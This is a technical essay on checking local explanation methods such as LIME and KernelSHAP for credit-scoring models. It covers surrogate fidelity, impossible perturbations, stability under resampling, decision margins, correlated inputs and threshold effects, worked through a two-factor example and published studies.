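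An exact calculation needs 2^M groups, more than a million for 20 factors. KernelSHAP, their approximation, samples some of the groups. For each one it keeps the applicant's values for the factors in the group, fills in the others from background data, and records the complex model's average output. Then it regresses these averages on ones and zeros that mark which factors were in the group, with weights of

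(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The empty group and the full group get infinite weight, which forces the regression to match both the average score and the applicant's score exactly.

With two factors, both one-factor groups get a weight of ½, and KernelSHAP minimises

½(0.5 − φ_debt)² + ½(0 − φ_volatility)²

subject to the two values adding up to −0.3. The solution is again +0.1 and −0.4.

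These weights define an unusual neighbourhood. With ten factors, an artificial applicant who shares only one with the real applicant gets as much weight as one who shares nine, and 70 times the weight of one who shares five. Most of the inputs behind an explanation may therefore be far from the applicant it concerns. KernelSHAP also usually fills in missing factors as if they were independent, so, like LIME, it can create impossible people.

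Software often samples each group together with its complement, the factors left out, because this makes the estimates more accurate. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) explained the improvement in *PolySHAP*. They proved that this paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a regression with a term for every pair of factors, even though it doesn't fit those terms.

### A positive contribution with a negative slope

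For this applicant, debt has a Shapley value of +0.1 and a slope of −0.6. Both numbers are correct. The slope compares the applicant with someone who has slightly more debt and the same steady income. The Shapley value compares the applicant with the average over everyone, and half of its calculation comes from the ordering in which debt is considered before income is known, when high debt looks bad.

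Reducing the applicant's debt from 0.5 to 0 would raise the score from −0.3 to 0, so the model would rate the applicant as riskier. Yet someone who read the +0.1 as advice would tell the applicant to pay off debt. Increasing debt to 0.6 would lower the score to −0.36 but raise debt's Shapley value to 0.12.

The sign of a Shapley value can mislead even when factors don't interact. In a linear model, a factor's Shapley value is its slope times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. So anyone with below-average debt gets a negative value for debt, even if more debt always adds risk.

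Shapley values add up exactly for any model, however strongly its factors interact, because the method forces them to. People sometimes find this reassuring, but it doesn't show that an additive description fits the model. The description can be wrong for groups that contain only some of the factors.

| Factors known | Average score | Additive description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.1 |
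| Volatility | 0 | −0.4 |
| Both | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The description matches the model exactly in the first and last rows, as it is required to, and is wrong by 0.4 in each of the other two. The error arises because the description splits each interaction's effect equally among the factors involved, as a theorem by Fumagalli and colleagues shows. Debt on its own accounts for 0.5 and the interaction for −0.8, so giving half of the −0.8 to each factor leaves debt with 0.1 and volatility with −0.4.

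*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises this equal division. If an output is nonzero only when all the factors are known, every factor gets the same share, whatever its value. Equal division is a reasonable convention, but the resulting shares don't show that the factors interacted.

A second invented score, 0.2d + 0.5v, shows what information is lost. It has no interaction, but for this applicant it also gives −0.3, with the same Shapley values of +0.1 for debt and −0.4 for volatility. An analyst could not tell the two scores apart from the applicant's Shapley values, even though more debt raises this score and lowers the first.

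Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method whose contributions add up to the gap and that treats each factor separately when the model has no interactions. If the complex model could be any of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, nobody can use these contributions to predict better than random guessing whether raising a factor raises the output. This is a worst-case result, and someone who knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear, can do better.

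Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. Here two queries are enough. At v = −0.8, the score is −0.24 for a debt of 0.4 and −0.36 for a debt of 0.6, so more debt lowers the score.

### No method is best for every neighbourhood

LIME and KernelSHAP are both weighted regressions. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extended the comparison to eight common methods, each of which finds the linear model that best matches the complex model over some set of inputs around the case. The methods differ in which inputs they use and in whether they measure the match by comparing outputs or slopes. Applying several of them to the same applicant shows how much the explanation depends on the method.

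| Method | How it changes the case | Debt | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny changes to each factor | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to every factor | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Occlusion | One factor at a time replaced by its average | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | All factors moved together from their averages to the applicant's values | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| KernelSHAP | Groups of factors replaced by other applicants' values | 0.1 | −0.4 |

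The last two rows match because the score is so simple, and they can differ for other models.

Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They showed that however well a linear explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all inputs. For the two-factor score, every linear formula is wrong by 2 or more for at least one applicant. The local approximation at d = 0.5 and v = −0.8 does much worse at the opposite corner, where an applicant has the lowest debt and the most volatile income. It predicts a score of 2.4, and the true score is −3.

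The theorem does not apply when the complex model is itself linear, so Han and colleagues use that case as a sanity check. They argue that a good method should then return the model's coefficients. Gradient and SmoothGrad do this for continuous factors, while LIME, KernelSHAP and the others return something closer to each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend Gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data. This is good advice for someone asking how sensitive the model is to each factor, but a lender who wants to split the gap between an applicant and the average into each factor's share needs the multiplied version.

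Further tests used national life-expectancy figures and 9,871 applications for home equity credit. Each test changed the factors that a method had ranked as either most or least important, and measured how far the prediction moved. Methods that replace or rescale factors did best when the test replaced factors with zero, while Gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise. A fidelity test thus favours methods that use the same neighbourhood as the test, which matters when interpreting the results of newer methods.

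### Local surrogates that bend

If a straight line fits badly, the analyst can shrink the neighbourhood or use a more flexible surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, December 2025) proposes a method, HF-LIME, that changes both the surrogate and the sampling. LIME samples widely and then gives distant inputs less weight. HF-LIME instead draws a random direction and a random distance, so that most perturbations start out close to the case. It then fits a spline made of straight segments, which can change slope at chosen points and include products of factors.

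Tests of the spline method covered five datasets, including one on credit, with three types of complex model and six kernel widths. On average, its typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of sampling with a linear surrogate, reduced LIME's error by 47% on its own, and the spline removed about a third of what remained. Much of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, which did not make the explanations harder to read.

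The gain from fitting a spline also depended on the complex model. On the credit data at a width of 0.5, the errors in predicted probability for a random forest were 0.205 with LIME, 0.095 with LEMON and 0.049 with HF-LIME. For a neural network they were 0.258, 0.152 and 0.140, so the spline improved only slightly on LEMON. In a few other settings LEMON was the most accurate of the three. The test inputs were all drawn in the same way as the training samples for LEMON and HF-LIME, which by Han and colleagues' argument puts LIME at a disadvantage.

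In March 2026, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), replaced the linear surrogate with a tree whose questions have gradual answers. The procedure fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted perturbations, turns each hard yes-or-no split into a smooth curve, and then adjusts all the splits together to match the complex model. They explained a neural network on eight datasets and measured R² on the perturbations. Four of the results show the range:

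| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on every dataset except Ames, where the plain linear surrogate did clearly better. On California, an ordinary tree achieved most of the gain. The neural tree was also less stable than the linear surrogate on some datasets. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same case was 0.98 with the linear surrogate and 0.82 with the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may help an analyst find a better explanation. That could be true for someone who runs the method many times, but an applicant who receives one explanation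 can't tell whether it is one of the better ones.

Both papers describe their surrogates as readable, but neither reports testing this with readers. A linear surrogate with five factors consists of five numbers. A spline surrogate is a list of segments, each with a starting point and a slope, and some segments multiply two factors together. A reader can follow one path through an ordinary tree from the first question to the answer, but in the neural tree, a case just past a threshold goes partly down both branches, so several end points contribute to the output.

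Both methods can reduce the surrogate to one number per factor, which restores much of its readability. Shrestha and colleagues add up the terms that involve each factor, while Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the explanation as the tree's slopes at the case when they analyse how smoothly the explanation changes. But the published fidelity is that of the full surrogate, including its bends. For the two-factor score, a local surrogate with a product term would have an R² of 1 in a box of any size. Someone who saw only its slopes, −0.6 and 1.0, would have the same linear description as before, with an R² of 0.50 at h = 1.

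## Testing whether a local approximation is good enough to use

The accuracy a local approximation needs depends on how the lender will use it. A rough fit may be enough for an analyst who only wants to know which of two hundred factors to look at first, but telling an applicant what would change the decision requires a closer fit.

### Five conditions

Consider again the applicant with debt d = 0.5 and income volatility v = −0.8, whose two-factor score is −0.3. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a score above −0.2. An analyst wants to tell this applicant that the model accepts the application, that income volatility currently affects the score more than debt does, and that the model would still accept the application if both rose a little. The approximation must meet five conditions to support this statement.

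1. *It matches the model at the case itself.* Otherwise it explains a score the applicant did not get. The linear surrogate fitted to all possible inputs within 1 of this applicant gives a score of −0.1, which is a refusal, although the model accepts.
2. *It beats a trivial predictor nearby, on fresh inputs.* The constant −0.3 matches the model perfectly at the case, but it contains no information about debt or volatility. The inputs have to be fresh because a surrogate with many coefficients can reproduce the quirks of the sample that produced it.
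3. *The inputs are possible and plausible.* A slope fitted to people who could not exist may describe nobody the lender will ever meet.
4. *The named factors survive resampling.* If a second run of the same method puts debt first instead of volatility, the lender has no grounds for telling the applicant that volatility matters more.
5. *The error is smaller than the margin on which the decision turns.*

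An approximation can meet four of these and fail the fifth.

### When the decision turns on a small margin

Suppose the applicant's debt and volatility both rise by 0.2. The approximation, −0.3 − 0.6a + b, gives −0.3 − 0.12 + 0.2 = −0.22, so the applicant would still get the loan. The model gives 0.7 + 2 × 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.14, which means a refusal.

R², the usual measure of fit, is an excellent 0.96 for this approximation in the box with half-width 0.2, the largest box centred on this applicant that contains no impossible inputs. The typical error in the box is 0.027, but the error is 2ab, which grows towards the corners and reaches 0.08 there. The applicant has moved to a corner, where the error is larger than the 0.02 gap between the approximate score and the cut-off above it.

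The analyst therefore has to compare the error with the distance to the cut-off. If E is the largest error in the neighbourhood, c is the cut-off and g(z) is the approximate score for an input z, the approximation settles the decision at z only if

|g(z) − c| > E

Here E is 0.08 and c is −0.2. An approximate score below −0.28 means the model accepts, and one above −0.12 means it refuses. A score in between isn't enough to tell which.

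Across the whole box, the approximation gives the wrong decision for about 4% of inputs. Its error rate is higher among the 28% of inputs that the model refuses, where it misses about one in eight.

The analyst can answer a single what-if question like this one by querying the model once, without an approximation. The approximation is useful for general statements about a neighbourhood, which depend on knowing E. The analyst can derive E from the formula for the two-factor score, but has to estimate it for a real model.

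In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024), the user instead sets a minimum fidelity, and the method searches around the case for the largest box in which the explanation meets that minimum at every input. For this applicant, requiring an error of at most 0.02 would give a box with a half-width of 0.1. According to the paper, a finite number of queries can certify a box only approximately, because it contains infinitely many inputs. Rare large errors are easy to miss even with two factors. In the box with half-width 0.2, the error exceeds 0.07 for less than 1% of inputs, and 100 random queries would miss all of them 44% of the time. An analyst would find them at once by querying a few corners of the box.

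### A good average can hide a poor fit at the case

Burger tested how fidelity varies with distance from the case. The complex model was a small neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 inputs to which the network gave a probability very close to 50%, fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 perturbations of each, and compared the two models on another 4,500.

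Burger scored the match with Target-Model Skill, the same skill score that can rate a global surrogate:

TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

where D is the average squared difference from the complex model f over a stated set of inputs, g is the surrogate and r is a reference predictor. Here r was a constant, the network's average output on the perturbations used for fitting. The score therefore reads like R².

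| Distance from the case | Share of test inputs | Squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The respectable-looking skill of 0.74 mostly describes inputs far from the case, where almost four-fifths of the test inputs lay. Close to the case, the squared error was 0.109, twice the overall figure. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points between the surrogate and the network. At the case itself, the average gap was 19 points, so where the network gave 50%, the surrogate might give 31% or 69%. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

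Burger's test was a hard one because it used cases on the network's decision boundary and perturbed them with noise that had a standard deviation of 1, on data only about three units across. An approximation fitted to a narrower neighbourhood would probably have been more accurate near the case. Still, any method that samples widely, as LIME does by default, can produce the same pattern, and a single overall score will not show it. Burger recommends keeping the overall score and also measuring the fit at the case and in any region that matters for the explanation.

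The choice of reference also matters. In the two-factor example, the global surrogate g = d is off by 0.8 for the applicant, so almost any local approximation would look skilful beside it. A constant equal to the average score nearby is a much stronger reference.

### Counting impossible inputs

In another experiment, Burger counted how many perturbations broke a physical rule. The data were US census records with five numerical factors: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Burger chose 250 people and made 5,000 artificial versions of each person's record by adding random noise. Of these versions, 72.9% were impossible, mostly because capital gains or losses were negative.

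For a person with no capital gains or losses, noise makes each value negative half the time, so 75% of samples contain at least one impossible negative value. Noise that preserved the correlations between factors gave a similar rate, 73.2%. Drawing samples from the 150 most similar real people produced no impossible inputs.

These rates depend heavily on which factors are included. When Burger ran LIME's own sampling on six factors, including occupation and marital status but not capital gains, only 0.2% of the generated inputs were impossible. But a test for unusual combinations, set to flag about 10% of real people, flagged 36% of the generated inputs. So an analyst needs separate counts of inputs that break a written rule (no negative balances, no credit history longer than the applicant's life) and inputs that are merely unlike real cases.

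Neither count shows that the surrogate is inaccurate. Strange inputs may be useful for testing how a model behaves under strange conditions, but an explanation meant for ordinary applicants should be based on inputs that resemble theirs.

### Whether the named factors survive resampling

In the remaining experiment, Burger kept the same complex model, a random forest trained on census records, and varied only the method of sampling around each of 250 people. For each person, Burger first fitted a surrogate to 1,500 draws from the 150 most similar people in the training data. Burger then recorded how often another sampling method changed the factor with the largest coefficient, and measured each surrogate's error on 50 similar people not used in training.

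| Sampling | Top factor changed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the same similar people | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical factors shuffled among them | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical factors shuffled among them | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All factors shuffled among them | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampling | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

The original explanations had an error of 0.0064. Repeating the draw changed the top factor for one person in twelve. Shuffling, which breaks the links between factors, changed it for up to one in five, with almost no effect on the error. An analyst who looked only at fidelity would have had no reason to prefer one explanation to another, even where the top factors differed.

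With LIME's own sampling, the top factor changed for nine in ten people and the error nearly tripled. LIME's sampling differs from the others in several ways, including how far from the person it draws samples, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues devised two indices for this problem in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), using credit data as their example. The analyst runs LIME several times on the same case with the same settings and compares the runs in pairs.

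- The *Variables Stability Index* measures whether the runs name the same factors. If each run names seven factors and two runs have five in common, that pair scores 5/7, or 71%. The index is the average over all pairs.
- The *Coefficients Stability Index* measures whether the runs give a factor similar coefficients. Each run yields a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient it reports. For each factor, the analyst calculates the share of pairs whose intervals overlap, then averages over the factors.

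Visani and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on about 39,000 loan applications pooled from Italian lenders, then ran LIME ten times on one applicant whom the ensemble had correctly rated as a good payer. When the kernel width and penalty were well chosen, the runs gave consistent explanations. The main factors were the applicant's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments in the past year, which makes financial sense. Each run gave a different explanation when those settings were badly chosen. Ten runs took about ten seconds on a laptop, so computing time is no reason to skip the test.

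Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard. Two wide intervals can overlap even if one coefficient is positive and the other negative, so it helps to check the signs too. Visani and colleagues also warn that stable explanations can still approximate the model poorly. In the two-factor example, for instance, default LIME would give debt nearly the same misleading positive coefficient on every run with enough samples.

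A wider neighbourhood gives more stable coefficients but can make the explanation less local. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the highest stability that still leaves a relevant local explanation, and uses R² to measure the fit.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos add a measure called regularity, the average similarity between a case's explanation and those of its neighbours. The two-factor score has slopes of −0.6 and 1.0 at the applicant's position, and −0.4 and 1.2 for someone with debt of 0.6 and volatility of −0.7. The similarity between these two pairs of slopes is 0.98, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Low regularity is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove a fault, because a tree ensemble's output may really jump between two neighbours.

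### How many test inputs

An analyst who wants to know how often the approximation and the model reach different decisions in a neighbourhood can draw random inputs from it and count. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a sample size that is sufficient whatever the true rate is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error in the estimate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence, n is ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 inputs. An estimate within one point needs 18,445. If the analyst tests the approximations for 100 applicants and wants 95% confidence that all 100 estimates are within five points, each estimate needs 1,659 inputs.

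The formula does not depend on the number of factors, so 738 inputs work as well for 200 factors as for two. It holds only if the inputs are independent and come from the stated neighbourhood, and if the analyst fixed the approximation before drawing them.

A quicker test works for very good approximations. If the approximation agrees with the model on 59 random inputs in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 5%. The approximation in the margin example has a true rate of about 4%, but it would usually fail this test, because it would agree on all 59 inputs only 9% of the time.

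A lender can run 738 queries in moments, but an outsider who sees only past decisions has to wait for real applicants to fall inside the neighbourhood. In the two-factor example, the box with half-width 0.2 contains 4% of all applicants, so an outsider would need records of about 18,450 applicants to find 738 inside it. With ten independent factors and a box that covers a fifth of each range, the outsider would need records of more than seven billion applicants.

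Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) that this obstacle is general. They define an explanation's local loss as the share of real cases in its region for which the explanation and the model give different decisions. The user chooses an acceptable loss, and the overall measure is the share of cases whose explanations have a higher loss. Averaging the losses would not distinguish a method that is terrible for a few people from one that is mediocre for many.

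They showed that the data needed to estimate this share grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest region. They also proved that, in the worst case, an auditor can't avoid this by pooling weak evidence from many regions. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a tiny share of the population, at most one in 19,683 when there are ten factors.

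Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who pool their decisions and explanations cannot verify a lender's explanations when the model has many factors. An auditor would need more access to the model. They also stress that a low loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, a region that contains only the case itself always has a loss of zero, so a report of the loss should include the region's size.

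### Same explanation, same decision

Some explanations are rules or lists of factors that do not predict a score, so an analyst cannot measure their error directly. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures that also work for these explanations. Its example is a classifier that labels a photograph "savannah" and explains the label with "contains a zebra".

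*Consistency* is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision. For example, every photograph explained by "contains a zebra" should be labeled "savannah". *Sufficiency* is the probability that another case to which the explanation applies gets the same decision, even if its own explanation is different. A photograph that contains a zebra should be labeled "savannah" even if its explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

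For the two-factor score, suppose the explanation for accepting the applicant is "volatility is below −0.5 and debt is above 0". This rule applies to 12.5% of applicants, but the model accepts only 48% of those it covers, so its sufficiency is 0.48. The narrower rule "volatility is below −0.75 and debt is above 0.4" has a sufficiency of 1 but applies to fewer than 4% of applicants. Default LIME does badly on consistency because it gives the same explanation to everyone who shares this applicant's bins, and the model accepts only 23% of them.

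Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP values have perfect consistency. A person's values add up to the difference between their score and a fixed average, so two people with identical values must have the same score. In practice, two people rarely have identical values.

The measures are also hard to estimate when explanations are rare. An analyst can check an explanation only if it turns up at least twice, so the sample has to grow with the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as their own explanations, so the true value of both measures was exactly 1. For a tree with 2,048 end points, it took 4,300 cases for the estimate to reach 0.9. On six datasets, the estimated consistency of unrounded SHAP values was between 0 and 0.03, although the true value was 1. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95 on census records but left it at zero on a chess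 dataset.

Consistency and sufficiency also depend on who the applicants are. When the census data was split into two groups with different shares of high earners, a rule-based method called Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other. A lender that enters a new market should therefore repeat the test there.

### Explanation tools on lending models

The largest public test on credit data comes from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that worked with Stanford researchers. It covered five companies' tools and four open-source versions. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and regulations discourage giving more than four. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) therefore used each tool to name four factors behind each of 3,000 hypothetical refusals. Applicants counted as refused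 if a model trained on credit bureau records gave them a default probability above 10%.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the rejection, so the researchers tested the named factors in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on all four factors and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something else must have mattered. This roughly tests whether the four factors were sufficient for the rejection. Second, they changed the four factors in the applicant's favour and recorded how far the predicted default probability fell. They used four randomly chosen factors as a baseline.

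| How the tool chose the four factors | Complex models: matched applicants accepted | Complex models: change in default probability | Logistic regression: matched applicants accepted | Logistic regression: change in default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

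On complex models, LIME's factors were barely better than random ones in the first test, and changing them in the direction that should have lowered the predicted risk raised it slightly. On the logistic regression, LIME did much better and produced the largest fall in risk. An analyst who tried LIME on a simple model first would have got a misleading impression of how it performs on a complex one.

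Tools that ranked factors by the absolute size of their SHAP values did worse on complex models than tools that used only positive values. Ranking by absolute size can put a factor that helped the applicant on a list of reasons for refusal.

Even the best tools explained only part of a decision. Changing the four factors they identified moved at most 15% of refused applicants below the 10% threshold on the complex models. Those models had hundreds of factors, many of them related, and changing only four had little effect. A lender should not present changing those four factors as a way to get the loan.

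For complex models, the tools that chose the largest positive SHAP values still agreed on only 1.8 of the four factors on average. Much of the disagreement among accurate tools disappeared when Blattner and colleagues grouped related factors, such as different measures of late mortgage payments. They had only three sets of LIME results, and their models had not gone through the revision that a lender's would, so the exact percentages may not hold for lenders' models. Any lender can easily copy their comparison with random factors.

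### No universal threshold

None of these studies gives a number above which an explanation is good enough. Burger argues that no universal threshold exists, because the acceptable error depends on the application and the consequences of a mistake. Burger also advises against combining fidelity, valid inputs and stability into one score, because that would require deciding how much stability makes up for a given loss of fidelity. Burger writes that the aim is "not to certify an explanation as trustworthy" but to make its limits easier to assess.

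*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying the conditions under which a model's explanations are reliable separately from those under which its predictions are. The method certifies explanations where a statistical lower bound on their faithfulness is above one threshold and an upper bound on their instability is below another. Separate certification is useful because a model can predict well in conditions where its explanations fail. Someone still has to choose the two thresholds, so the certificate does not contradict Burger's argument.

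Germany's actuaries reached a similar position. A working group's report for their professional association, the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asks when a model counts as sufficiently explained. It takes its main criteria from a European Commission expert group:

- People can understand and trace the model's decisions.
- If the decisions affect people's lives, an explanation is available in time and suits the recipient's knowledge.
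- The organisation can explain how far the model shapes its decisions, why it has the design it has, and why the organisation uses it.

The working group says that how strictly these principles apply depends on the audience and the use. A supervisor needs comprehensive information about the model, while a customer usually needs a simple account of the main factors. A model that sets insurance prices needs a high degree of explanation, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. A model that flags claims for a fraud investigator needs less explanation, because the investigator still has to find evidence.

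The report, which is not an official position of the profession, gives more specific advice on using explanation methods. Analysts should have a better reason for choosing a method than its availability in a software library. They should check its assumptions, see whether slightly different settings change the result, and estimate the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, or repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. They should also compare different implementations of the same method on simple examples, because the results can differ materially. The two-factor score would be a good example to use, since anyone can work out the right answers by hand.

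### An order of checks

Before fitting anything, the analyst should write down the claim the explanation must support, the neighbourhood the claim covers and how large an error would make it false. It then makes sense to check the inputs first, because every later result depends on them.

| Check | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None breaks a written rule, and odd combinations are about as rare as among real cases | Sample from similar real cases, or cut off the impossible part, and fit again |
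| The case itself | The gap between the two scores is small compared with the distance to the cut-off | Narrow the neighbourhood, or force the approximation through the case |
| Fresh inputs, near and far | The approximation clearly beats a constant at each distance | Narrow the neighbourhood, or add a curve or a product of factors |
| Repeated runs | About ten runs give the same leading factors with the same signs | Draw more samples; if two factors still change places, report them as equally important or as a group |
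| Decision margin | The largest error found is smaller than the distance to the cut-off | Limit the statement to smaller changes, or query the model about the exact change |

After any repair, the analyst should go back to the first check and draw new test inputs. Trying several neighbourhoods on the same 738 inputs and keeping the best would make the chosen one look better than it is.

In the two-factor example, the approximation with half-width 0.2 passes every check except the last. Halving the box cuts the largest error to 0.02. If debt and volatility both rise by 0.1, the approximate score is −0.26 and the model's own score is −0.24. The approximate score is 0.06 below the cut-off, which is more than the largest error, so the analyst can say that the model would still accept. For a rise of 0.2 in both, the analyst should report the model's own answer, which is a refusal.

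Some cases will fail the test no matter how the analyst adjusts the neighbourhood, because the model's output near them is too irregular for a simple model to approximate. The lender can still report how particular changes to the inputs affect the model's output, but it should not issue a list of factors that it knows to be unreliable. Frequent failures are a serious problem where the law requires reasons for every refusal. The German working group advises using a readable model whenever one meets the requirements.

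## When a close fit still names the wrong factors

An approximation can match the complex model's outputs closely and still misidentify the factors the model uses. *Surrogate Fidelity* measured how closely pairs of language models matched in their outputs and in the importance of each part of the input. The outputs matched more closely in 360 of 385 comparisons. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one comparison scored 0.719 for outputs and 0.168 for importance. Credit models can fail in the same way when inputs correlate, when the score jumps at a threshold, or when the mix of applicants changes.

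### Correlated inputs

Suppose a complex model's score equals A, the applicant's card balance. The model doesn't use a second variable, B, the interest the applicant paid last month. Both variables are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. An analyst whose data contain only B fits a linear surrogate and gets 0.95 × B, with an R² of 0.95², or about 0.90. The analyst reports that interest determines the score, which is false. Testing the surrogate on new applicants won't expose the mistake, because balance and interest are correlated among them too, and repeating the fit will give the same answer.

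Giving the surrogate both inputs helps, but only with some fitting methods. Ordinary least squares would give A a coefficient of 1 and B a coefficient of 0. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which is lower for two medium coefficients than for one large one. With a penalty of 0.1, the coefficients are 0.64 for A and 0.31 for B. The R² is 0.99, even though B, which the complex model ignores, has about a third of the total weight.

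Shapley values have a similar problem, because there are two ways to fill in the unknown factors. The *interventional* version takes values from other applicants at random, as KernelSHAP usually does. The *observational* version uses values typical of applicants with the same known factors. For an applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, the interventional values are 1 for the balance and 0 for the interest. In the observational version, learning the interest first raises the expected score from 0 to 0.95, and learning the balance then adds only 0.05. If the balance comes first, it adds 1 and the interest adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.525 for the balance and 0.475 for the interest.

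Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between observational and interventional values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with factors the model does use. They also ranked the factors for each Lending Club loan applicant by both versions, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted odds of default far more, as expected, since changing a factor the model doesn't use has no effect.

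The observational version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. The observational version can also help a lender discover that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive factor that the lender deliberately left out.

To find out which input a model uses, the analyst can change A while holding B fixed, then change B while holding A fixed. In the card example, the first change moves the score by the same amount, and the second has no effect. This shows which input the formula uses, but large changes produce unrealistic applicants. If both factors follow bell curves, fewer than one in 1,000 people with average interest have a balance one standard deviation above the average. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives a more extreme example,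 a person under 16 with a driving licence. A change of 0.3 in the balance is more realistic, because differences of that size are common among people who pay the same interest.

When two inputs are always equal, real cases give no way to separate their effects. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved that in this situation, for models whose output is constant within each cell of a grid, interventional SHAP values reveal nothing about the model's predictions for real cases beyond the prediction already given. This is because the values depend partly on the model's output for combinations of inputs that never occur, and that output could be anything.

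Another remedy is to treat the balance and the interest as a single factor. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) scores factors as a group, because dividing importance among near-duplicates can hide a strong signal or count it twice. A follow-up, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), tested the approach on artificial data with three blocks of correlated factors, where the order of importance of the blocks was known. Both its method and SHAP ranked the blocks correctly. Within a block, its method tended to pick out one representative factor, while local methods such as SHAP spread the credit among the factors. Grouping can therefore show that card debt matters more than income, but not whether the model uses the balance or the interest.

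A lender may have two equally good models, one relying on the balance and the other on the interest (the Rashomon effect). A faithful ranking has to put a different factor first for each model, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or leave the two factors tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in a proof checked in the Lean language, that when inputs correlate in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (without ties). Someone explaining one fixed model can give up stability and query that model. A lender that retrains every month would do better to report the two factors as a group. Otherwise, refused applicants may get different reasons from one month to the next though nothing about them has changed.

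### Cliffs and thresholds

A different problem arises when the model's output jumps. Suppose the score is 0 for anyone with debt below 0 and 1 for everyone else. The analyst fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly within a distance h of an applicant whose debt is 0.1.

| Half-width h | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | undefined, because the score does not vary |
| 0.15 | 2.78 | 0.42 |
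| 0.2 | 2.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The analyst can get almost any slope from 0 to 2.9 by choosing the width of the neighbourhood. None of the positive slopes describes the model, whose score is flat on both sides of a single jump. R² is a poor guide to the width. With a smooth formula, a narrower neighbourhood gives a closer fit, but once this neighbourhood includes the jump, widening it raises R², so an analyst who chose the width by R² would pick the widest. For an applicant exactly at the threshold, R² is 0.75 at every width, but the slope is 0.75/h, where h is the half-width, so it rises from 0.75 to 75 as h shrinks from 1 to 0.01.

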